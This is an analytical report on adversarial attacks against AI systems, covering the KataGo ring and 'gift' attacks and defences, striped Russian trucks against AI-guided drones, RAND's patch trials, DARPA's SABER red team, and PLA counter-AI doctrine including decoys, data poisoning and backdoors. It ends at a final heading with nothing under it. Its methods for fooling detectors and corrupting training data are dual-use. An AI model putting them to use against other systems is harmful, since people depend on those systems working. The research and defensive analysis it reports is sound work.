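In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting some of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

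Their second defence was an arms race in which, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. For the third defence, they trained a new Go program of about top-human strength using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and they thought this might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

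The results below come from the same paper. The attacker always searched 600 visits per move. The last column gives the attacker's training effort as a percentage of the defended program's. The figure for the original attack is lower than the 14% given earlier because it uses a newer estimate of KataGo's training effort.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Training effort |
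|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
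| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

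The rise from 47% to 75% does not show that KataGo's defence got worse, because both the networks and the attackers changed between tests. The 467% figure is also misleading, since the transformer had little training, and adapting the existing attack to it took less effort than building it. The defences had some effect, since the newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

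The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the latest ring positions to the training data in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May version. He expects any one attacker to find and exploit one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, without discovering the many others.

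In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues still think the attacker has the advantage, because the attacker needs only one attack that the defender hasn't covered.

Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original ring attack, this cut the chance of a successful attack from about 70% to 24%. The test used a known attack, however, and Tseng and colleagues had found known attacks much easier to stop than new ones.

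Wang and colleagues had hoped that training against a varied population of opponents would work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this type in another two-player setting. The methods made programs harder to exploit than training alone did, but every fixed program eventually lost more than half its games to an attacker trained against it. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot security, where defences repaired particular failures and later attacks targeted those defences. The search for faults may also be getting easier, since *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that, without training an attacker, looks for situations in which a program fails.

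### What a military attacker would need

A government could easily afford the computing power. Getting access to the enemy's model, or a close copy, is harder. A million physical trials, run once a minute day and night, would take nearly two years, so the attacker needs software it can run on its own computers. It also needs a good simulation, because a simulated truck differs from a real one in ways that a simulated Go board does not, and a pattern that works in simulation may fail in dust or at dusk.

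Access to an enemy's AI probably depends on the type of system. Cheap drones are often captured in a long war, and a drone that recognises targets by itself has to carry its classifier on board. Engineers who recover the classifier intact can test it as often as they like, though encryption may prevent this. Software at a headquarters is much better protected. An opponent sees only what the enemy does after the software makes a recommendation, perhaps days later and after several officers have changed it, so the opponent gets far too few results to train on. Access is likely to be worst at the start of a war, before either side has captured much, which is when Jacob Simpson expected the enemy's software to be weakest.

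An attacker may need only a close copy of the target system. Wang and colleagues warned that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it on a secret one, which is a particular risk for military models adapted from public ones. But their own attacking program won only 3.5% and 6.1% of its games when they used it without adjustment against two other programs. Weaknesses differed even between versions of KataGo. An attacking program that beat the newest network nearly every time without search won only about 22% of games against an older one. A force that often retrains its drone classifiers may therefore spoil an attack without knowing that the attack exists. The ring attack suggests that this protection is limited, because it exploited a weakness that many programs shared and a person could understand.

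### Can AI handle the unfamiliar?

The assumption that AI cannot cope with anything new is out of date for the largest current models, but some arguments for counter-AI rest on it. Lopez's plan to flood enemy software with senseless behaviour partly does.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. The player has to explore each one to learn its rules and goal, then reach that goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Each level is scored on efficiency. If a strong human player finishes in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%.

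According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. If Astra had finished every level with equal efficiency, 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

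This is weak evidence about a small image classifier aboard a drone. Astra can try an action, see what happens and change its plan, while the classifier typically can't find out whether its label was right. As with Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects, a large general model's score is a poor guide to what a small specialised network can do. Planning software at a headquarters could use a model like Astra, so Lopez's methods now look weaker against headquarters than against drones.

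A high score also does not show how a system would fare against an opponent looking for its faults. ARC-AGI-3 averages scores over environments that are the same for every player and were not built around Astra's mistakes, while exploitability depends on how a system does against the opponent best able to beat it. KataGo also had an excellent average, yet an amateur beat it. A closer test of exploitability would freeze a model like Astra and let an attacker play a million games against it.

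## Striped trucks against AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The researchers who beat KataGo could play against it a million times. Whoever painted stripes on Russian army trucks in May 2026 probably had no such access to the software in Ukraine's drones, so they had to guess what would confuse it.

Ukraine was then attacking the roads that supply Russian troops far behind the front. Mid-range strikes like these quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying a report in The Telegraph. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with a polystyrene body, which Ukraine had used since the spring. Each Hornet costs $6,000 according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, or about $4,600 according to Vesti.bg.

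### What the photographs show

Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces one of the first images, which shows a KamAZ truck in zebra stripes and comes from a social media post of 29 May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, examined the photographs that had appeared by 1 June. They show heavy KamAZ and Ural trucks in at least two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the dark areas were fresh black paint or the trucks' usual dark green.

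The paint is probably meant to counter AI-guided drones, but this is an inference. Russian military bloggers described it as a defence against the Hornet's AI. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, said the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report. The pictures don't show how many trucks carry the paint, or whether the army ordered it or a few units tried it on their own. The location of the KamAZ in one photograph is also unknown, according to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026).

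Nobody has published a measurement of whether the paint works. Strike videos can't show whether it does, because they include only trucks that a drone found. A proper test would need two figures that Tochnyi's 130 strikes don't provide: the number of striped and plain trucks that passed within view of the drones, and the share of each that the software reported.

### Where in an attack the paint could help

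RFE/RL describes the Hornet's attack as "choose-and-forget". The software may flag an object in the video, an operator selects it, and the drone then dives on it without further steering. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told the broadcaster that a human always authorises the strike. Some experts think the Hornet could carry out the whole attack alone. Both could be true, since operators may choose not to use that ability.

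Newdick thinks the stripes were more likely meant to disrupt the search for targets than the final dive, which was the aim suggested in the post of 29 May. Newdick's explanation makes better sense because once an operator has selected a truck, the drone only has to keep following the same object, and bold stripes might even make that easier. During the search, however, one operator may be supervising several drones, and may never look at a stretch of road if the software fails to flag the truck on it.

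An operator who does look will recognise a striped truck at once, probably sooner than a plain one. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expected the stripes to have little effect on a human operator, except perhaps a psychological one. It added that an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice them.

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so it would still show the truck's hot engine despite the stripes. The stripes may show faintly too, because dark paint warms up more than white paint in sunshine. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on thermal sensors. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said it also mattered how the drone combined its thermal and ordinary cameras, and whether the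 paint reduced the truck's heat signature.

### How stripes can push a truck out of distribution

A typical detector scores regions of an image on how likely they are to show a truck, and reports only those above a threshold. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian vehicles, the useful cues would include green paint and the "Z" symbol. Vesti.bg reports that the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. Presumably, little of that video showed striped trucks.

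The stripes change several of these cues at once. The early layers of an image network respond to sharp changes in brightness. On a plain green truck, many of those changes follow the truck's shape, such as the edges of the cab and the dark circles of the wheels. On a striped truck, the strongest changes run across the bodywork and wheels. Later layers receive combinations of edges that were rare or absent in training, and the score for "truck" may fall below the threshold, in which case the software reports nothing, as in the Marine trial.

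Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" and may work better than many people realise. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, connects this to brittleness. De Cubber also expected the paint to reduce a detector's performance, provided such patterns were missing from its training data.

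But an unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. Stripes don't change a truck's size, shadow or place on the road, and a detector that relies on those may still find the truck. Ukraine's engineers have also had years to learn from odd-looking Russian vehicles. Newdick lists trucks hung with logs, tanks under metal cages and "turtle tanks" covered in sheet metal. A detector trained on such vehicles may depend less on a clean outline than the experts' examples suggest.

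Ukrainian analysts were more doubtful. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises Defense Express's argument. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" paint in 1917 to make it harder for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's course, speed and distance. Drones with machine vision don't aim using those estimates. The news agency UNIAN reports that Ukrainian analysts therefore concluded that the paint makes practically no sense against drones.

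That conclusion doesn't follow, because paint that doesn't affect a drone's estimate of distance can still make the truck look unlike the training images. The points about operators and thermal cameras are much stronger, since they hold even if the paint completely fools the software.

Some pro-war Russian bloggers also mocked the idea. The channel Two Majors said the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had recognised both the truck and its camouflage, according to Charter97 (2026). This informal check used large general models rather than a small network on a drone. A clear photograph taken from the roadside is also easier to interpret than a few dozen pixels of moving video.

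### The tyres on Russian bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across its wings. The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare an image from their sensors with a stored image of the target.

A later remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, falls short of the proof that several outlets take it to be. In CSIS's transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she called tyres on an aircraft's wings a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer-vision models then have difficulty recognising a plane. She named no Russian aircraft in that passage and gave no test results. In an earlier interview, DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants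 ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, her colleague Michael Foster mentioned the Russian bombers, but he called defeating AI the "presumed" point of the tyres.

Newdick says that a senior American technologist "confirmed" the tyres' purpose, and Libertad Digital goes further, saying officials confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. The officials' words support only a general claim that tyres can make a plane harder for software to recognise. They don't show that any missile missed a bomber because of the tyres.

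### Computed patterns and the RAND trial

Stripes and tyres are guesses about what will confuse a detector. Researchers can instead compute a pattern against a particular model. They calculate how changing each part of the pattern would affect the detector's score, alter the pattern to lower the score, and repeat. For a pattern that has to work outdoors, they look for the one that minimises

S(δ) = average over v of s(δ, v)

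where δ is the pattern, v is a view of the vehicle from a certain distance and angle in a certain light, and s(δ, v) is the detector's score for the vehicle in that view. The average matters because a pattern that works from one position may fail from another.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, first tested how much an attacker needs to know. The researchers attacked a small classifier that was right on 73% of ordinary test images. Altering the images cut its accuracy to 8% when the attacker knew the whole model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data and had to build a substitute. Blurring the images used to train the substitute raised accuracy only to 20%. Secrecy therefore protected this classifier very little. But these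 attacks changed the image files directly, and an enemy in the field can usually change only what the camera sees.

The team then tested printed patches on a real Jeep Wrangler, attaching some to the vehicle and laying others beside its route. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove through dense foliage and high desert. The researchers used three detectors trained on different image collections and gave themselves full knowledge of each detector. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero.

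In the field, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them. At around that height, two of the detectors mistakenly reported the Jeep as two objects, but an operator would still see that something was there. The published account of the trial describes these effects and shows sample frames, but doesn't give a detection rate for each height or angle.

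The detectors were also poorly matched to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Still, all three located the Jeep in most frames without a patch. The trial is good evidence that success on a computer may not carry over to the field. It is weaker evidence about a current detector trained for the vehicles and terrain it will be used on.

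Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to fool a surveillance aircraft, which may be thousands of metres away. They considered such patterns unworkable on a moving vehicle, and judged that ordinary methods of concealment were often cheaper and more effective. They studied only hiding and left decoys for later work.

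They also calculated that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would let the software identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, or one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second. The calculation assumes the pattern's failures are spread evenly over the video, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a truck in one will probably miss it in the next. The real gaps between detections could be much longer, although a drone that circles the truck will eventually see it from a different angle.

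The study does not rule out an effect from the Russian stripes, because the drones see trucks from much closer than a surveillance aircraft does and the stripes are much larger than the details of a printed patch. Distance would also limit any effect the stripes have. In an invented example, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view films an eight-metre truck with stripes half a metre wide.

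| Distance | Length of truck in the image | Width of one stripe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 443 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 300 m | 44 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 13 pixels | less than 1 pixel |

At a kilometre, the black and white stripes would blend into grey, and the truck would look like an ordinary vehicle in an unusual colour. At 300 metres, the stripes would be barely visible. A zoom lens would let the drone resolve them from farther away, so a better camera could make the paint more effective against the software.

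DARPA's SABER programme aims to find out how such attacks work under field conditions. It is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their faults. DARPA says that adversarial attacks on AI have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. The planned tests are harder for the attacker than RAND's. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors. The test vehicles include a ground robot with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The organisers will also vary how much the team knows about each system.

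According to AFCEA, an American association for military electronics, SABER's first round was to take nine months and include four exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the defence company had won a $3.9 million contract by February 2026. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. These documents describe what SABER will test but give no detection rates, so they cannot yet confirm or correct RAND's conclusions.

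### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the pattern. The swirling design may be an early example of such a change, or just another crew's attempt at dazzle paint.

Zhang and colleagues measured one round of such a cycle in a radar simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify vehicles in radar images, then added the bright reflection of a small metal corner reflector to each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%, removing almost all the benefit of the trick, at least for the kind of reflector used in the retraining. The reflectors also made the vehicles more conspicuous,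 as stripes do.

The defender first has to notice the failure. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to send out as new software, but that the time needed to discover the problem depends on luck and on how often people check the results. A drone gives no alert when it fails to recognize a truck, so Ukraine might learn about the stripes sooner from photographs on Telegram than from its own drones.

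Moore said that if it takes six months to train a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. Her command wanted tools that would let ordinary analysts build a new vision model in seven days or less.

To see what difference this makes, let r be the number of days that Ukraine needs to notice a new pattern, retrain and update its drones. Let s be the number of days that Russia then needs to notice that the pattern has stopped working and repaint. If each new pattern works until the update, the share of time during which the trucks have protection is

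r / (r + s)

If s is ten days, the trucks are protected 95% of the time when r is 180 days, but only 41% of the time when r is seven days. Faster retraining therefore helps Ukraine even though Russia can always invent another pattern.

The formula overstates the benefit of painting the trucks. Russia has to repaint each truck by hand, while Ukraine can copy one new model to many drones. Ukraine's engineers could also digitally add random stripes to existing truck images instead of waiting for thousands of new photographs. A detector trained on enough patterns may learn to ignore paint and rely on shape, in which case the next pattern would give no protection. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless variety of designs.

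Keeping several different models, as Feldman and colleagues recommended, leaves each one weaker if training images are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues divided their training data among three models, each scored 10% to 12% under an attack that had reduced a single model trained on all the data to 18%.

### Missed trucks and civilian vehicles

Ukraine could also broaden what its detector counts as a military truck. De Cubber warned against broadening such categories too far, saying that a detector trained on military buses should not also count school buses. Mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones is a real danger because civilians also use the roads that Hornets patrol.

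To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a road carries 80 plain military trucks, 20 striped military trucks and 900 civilian vehicles. A narrow detector flags 90% of the plain trucks, 20% of the striped ones and 1% of the civilian vehicles. A broader detector also flags 90% of the plain trucks, but it flags 80% of the striped ones and 5% of the civilian vehicles.

| Detector | Plain trucks flagged | Striped trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
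|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 72 | 4 | 9 |
| Broad | 72 | 16 | 45 |

The broad detector finds 12 more military trucks but wrongly flags 36 more civilian vehicles. The share of false alerts rises from about one in nine to one in three. The increase is large because most of the traffic is civilian, so even a small rise in the error rate affects many vehicles. An operator can reject false alerts, but one who supervises several drones has little time to check each alert. If the drone attacks without an operator, each false alert could lead to a strike on civilians, toward whom the attacker has legal duties.

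Ukraine's third option is to train the detector specifically to look for stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so the paint could mark them as hostile. The detector would then recognize striped trucks without using looser criteria for trucks in general. Marijan warns that if the training is too aggressive, the detector might react to a similar design on a building or a logo on a civilian van. The training would also stop helping when Russia changed the paint.

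### What the paint has to achieve

An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, proposes judging deception by whether the enemy spends more to engage a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and by whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action. A decoy that costs more than the drone attacking it can therefore still be worthwhile if it lets real troops move.

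The author fought at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His example is a fake radio call from a trench that his side feared it had lost. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check. He says that he observed a human reaction, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a false signature to work for only a short time before the enemy retrains.

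Painted trucks don't fit the first half of his measure very well, because a Hornet that overlooks one truck may simply attack another, and Ukraine has wasted nothing. The paint has to justify its cost by keeping supplies moving, but it needs to save very few trucks to do that. With invented figures of $200 for a paint job and $60,000 for a loaded truck, the paint pays for itself if it saves more than one truck in 300 before the pattern stops working. Russia could therefore reasonably try it even if most of the sceptics' points are right.

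However, the calculation assumes that the paint does no harm. If the stripes hide one truck in 300 from the software but lead drone operators to spot two they would otherwise have missed, Russia loses more trucks than it would without the paint.

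## Decoys at Zhurihe and China's doctrine against military AI

Whoever painted stripes on Russian trucks probably wanted the drones' software to overlook the trucks, whereas decoys give the software too many targets. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) used decoys to make its opponent waste artillery fire and reveal its guns.

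### The exercise

*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 Defense One article by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, describes the exercise. A Blue Force, playing the enemy, used AI-assisted targeting in a night strike on the Red Force's artillery, and rising plumes suggested that it had destroyed one battery after another. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. The Red commander explained that he had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had fired at these and so given away its positions.

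The article gives neither a date nor a Chinese source for the exercise. It also leaves out the number of decoys and what Blue's software did, as opposed to the officers using it. Decoy guns fool people too, so they might also have fooled a Blue Force without AI.

Chinese exercises of this kind are mainly for training. Xinmin Evening News (2025) describes a battalion that played Blue for the first time in late 2018. One of its crews stayed hidden and ambushed several Red vehicles, but the directors still criticised the battalion for using the wrong tactics and not properly testing the unit in training. A Blue Force that loses may therefore have done its job well, and its defeat is weak evidence of whose equipment is better.

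The losses are simulated as well. Trevithick (2020) reported in *When You Get "Killed" In A Chinese Wargame Smoke Pops Out* that PLA troops "kill" each other with a system similar to laser tag. A laser can't follow the curved path of a shell, so the controllers presumably calculated or estimated the artillery losses. If so, the figure of more than half depends on how quickly and accurately they assumed Red could fire back.

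If the account is right, the PLA has practised deceiving a force that uses AI, and the ruse worked once under the PLA's own rules. That doesn't establish whether it would work against American software, because Blue's system was presumably Chinese.

### How decoys waste fire and expose the shooter

As an invented example, suppose Red has 20 real guns and 80 decoys. Blue's detector flags 90% of the real guns and 50% of the decoys, which produces 18 correct alarms and 40 false ones. Only 18 of the 58 alarms, or 31%, are real guns. In general, if there are N real guns and D decoys, and the detector flags a share a of the guns and a share b of the decoys, the share of alarms that are real is

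aN / (aN + bD)

Suppose also that Blue has ammunition for 30 fire missions, chooses among the alarms at random and destroys whatever it fires at. The table shows what happens as the detector changes.

| Detector | Real guns flagged | Decoys flagged | Alarms | Share that are real | Real guns destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 40 | 58 | 31% | 9 |
| Finds every real gun | 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% | 10 |
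| Flags 20% of decoys | 18 | 16 | 34 | 53% | 16 |
| Flags 10% of decoys | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% | 18 |
| Stricter: flags 60% of guns, 10% of decoys | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% | 12 |

Finding every real gun barely helps Blue, because the false alarms still use up most of its ammunition. Learning to reject decoys doubles the number of guns Blue destroys. Blue could also raise the confidence score that triggers an alarm, as in the last row, but it would then miss eight of the 20 guns.

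Red can answer a better detector with more decoys. If the share of decoys that the detector mistakes for real targets falls from 50% to 10%, Red needs 400 decoys instead of 80 to cause the same 40 false alarms. Red may be able to afford that many if they are painted plywood, but much less easily if they also need a heat source and a radar return.

Blue might require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. If that sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 16 real guns and 20 decoys pass both checks, so 45% of the confirmed alarms are real. The gain is smaller if the decoys imitate both the look and the heat of a gun, because they will then tend to pass both checks.

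Firing at a decoy also exposes the shooter. The enemy can locate a gun from its flash and sound, or by tracking its shell with counter-battery radar. Suppose Blue has ten firing units and each fire mission gives Red a 15% chance of locating the unit that fired. If Blue fires only at the 18 real guns it has found, each unit fires about twice, and the chance that Red locates it is 1 − 0.85², or 28%. If Blue has enough ammunition to fire at all 58 alarms, each unit fires about six times, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. A unit can reduce the danger by moving after every mission, but moving takes time, and at Zhurihe Blue moved too late.

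Automation makes this trap more effective if it removes the pause before firing. The American captain Paul Dolan wrote in *Like Moths to a False Flame* that forces in Ukraine often engage a target as soon as they detect it (Dolan, 2025). In *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035*, an American officer proposed that the US Army use deception to draw out a hidden enemy, so the idea isn't specifically Chinese (Pikner, 2021).

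### Data, algorithms and computing power

An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, set out a broader scheme for counter-AI in May 2025. It predicts that opponents such as the United States will rely heavily on AI. According to Defense One, the scheme divides counter-AI into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. The article is probably the 20 May piece by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie cited in the notes to *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025).

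An attack on data changes what goes into the model. Troops can fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar return, heat or engine vibration. They can also feed junk data into the enemy's network. Red's decoy guns were an attack of this kind. The scheme also includes planting corrupted examples in training data.

An attack on an algorithm exploits the way a model turns inputs into answers. PLA Daily lists logic tricks, specially designed inputs and interference with "reward" signals as ways to send the enemy's AI on fruitless searches. A reward is the score that a system trained by trial and error learns to maximise. For example, if a search drone earns a higher score for each new contact, an opponent might keep creating false contacts over an empty valley to hold it there. But many systems stop calculating rewards once training ends, so this would work only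 against those that still use such scores in service.

Adversarial inputs are the better-tested form of this attack. Yuwei Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment argued in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) that such inputs could delay or block an opponent's kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo also fits this category, since KataGo had the correct location of every stone but evaluated the position wrongly.

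An attack on computing power leaves the software unable to finish its work in time. The "hard-kill" version destroys or hacks data centres and communication links. The "soft-kill" version floods the area with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's computers have too many signals to process. Suppose a computer can handle 100 contacts a second and receives 150. After one minute it has a backlog of 3,000 contacts, and a new one must wait 30 seconds. If tracking software compares every new contact with every earlier one, its work grows faster than the number of contacts. It has 10,000 pairs to consider when there are 100 of each, and a million when there are 1,000.

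This is a sounder argument than Lopez's claim about computing power, because it depends on how many inputs there are, not how strange they are. The defender can respond by discarding low-priority contacts, but risks discarding a real one.

The categories overlap, because an adversarial input reaches the algorithm as data. PLA terminology also varies. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks as soft-kill methods, whereas the PLA Daily scheme puts such methods under data and algorithms.

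PLA Daily considers attacking all three parts at once the most reliable approach. This is plausible because countering an attack on one part requires the others to work. A headquarters that suspects decoys can compare several sensors only if it has computing power and working links. Its engineers need clean data to retrain a model with a known flaw.

### What the PLA has in the field

Newspaper articles are weak evidence of what an army can do. In January 2026 the People's Daily described AI-driven electronic warfare as moving from theory to active deployment, according to the digest Chinascope, which names no unit or system. Even the term "intelligentized warfare", which PLA writers use for war fought with AI-equipped weapons and tactics suited to them, has no official definition in Chinese law or defence white papers, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*.

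Defense One reports that in August 2023 a PLA air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. It also cites a 2024 Chinese study that proposes a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Because both examples concern seeing through an enemy's deception, they show that the PLA takes decoys seriously, but not that it can fool a foreign model.

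Chinese companies sell much of the equipment needed for attacks on data. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals. RealAI sells RealSafe, a defensive program that automatically builds test cases to fool AI models, a skill that is also useful for attack. These advertisements don't show whether the PLA has bought the products or whether they fool current detectors.

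*China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET at Georgetown University, identifies many PLA procurement requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, and others for tools that generate and recognise deepfakes. It covers more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024, according to UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, a Taiwanese news report from 2026.

According to the same report, the PLA has little combat experience from which to collect training data for its own AI, and American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence analyst, said its drones could still carry out only single tasks and could not operate as swarms of any size. The shortages of data and chips probably hinder attacks on algorithms more than they hinder the use of decoys, because searching an American model for hidden flaws would take computing power and a copy of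 the model, which an inflatable gun does not require.

### Training commanders to overrule the software

PLA writers worry that their own commanders could also trust a machine that is wrong. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that officers could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data, a form of automation bias. Morris and colleagues found similar concerns in a May article about a missile brigade, in which some officers relied too heavily on automated systems. Another article in the same series complained instead that many officers still preferred intuition to data.

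The recommended remedy is for operators to practise deciding when to trust the software. According to Defense One, instructors should add deception to simulations and run war games in which people and machines work together, so that operators learn to spot and reject bad advice. Later articles call for "cognitive consistency" between operators and their tools. The war games would include realistic enemy behaviour and produce plans quickly, so instructors could see when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and ask why.

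Such training could also teach officers to distrust good advice. If most recommendations in a war game are wrong, an officer can score well by rejecting everything. Instructors would need to vary how often the software fails, and count both the good recommendations officers reject and the bad ones they accept. The articles prescribe training but report no results from it.

PLA commentary bears on the American claim that China sees automation as a way to bypass fallible subordinates. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms", 2026) calls human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions and leaves final responsibility with people. Wang Ronghui, a PLA scholar quoted in Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), argues that winning depends on human initiative and creativity. These views count against the idea that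 the PLA wants to hand decisions to machines, but they don't show that junior officers may depart from a plan, which was the more important issue in the American argument.

The PLA is also under strong pressure to adopt AI quickly. RAND (2026) describes integrating AI into the PLA as a top priority of President Xi Jinping. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that PLA Daily urged the armed forces to speed up after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. Officers may find it hard to practise overruling software while their superiors press them to use more of it.

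### The Pentagon's decoy phones

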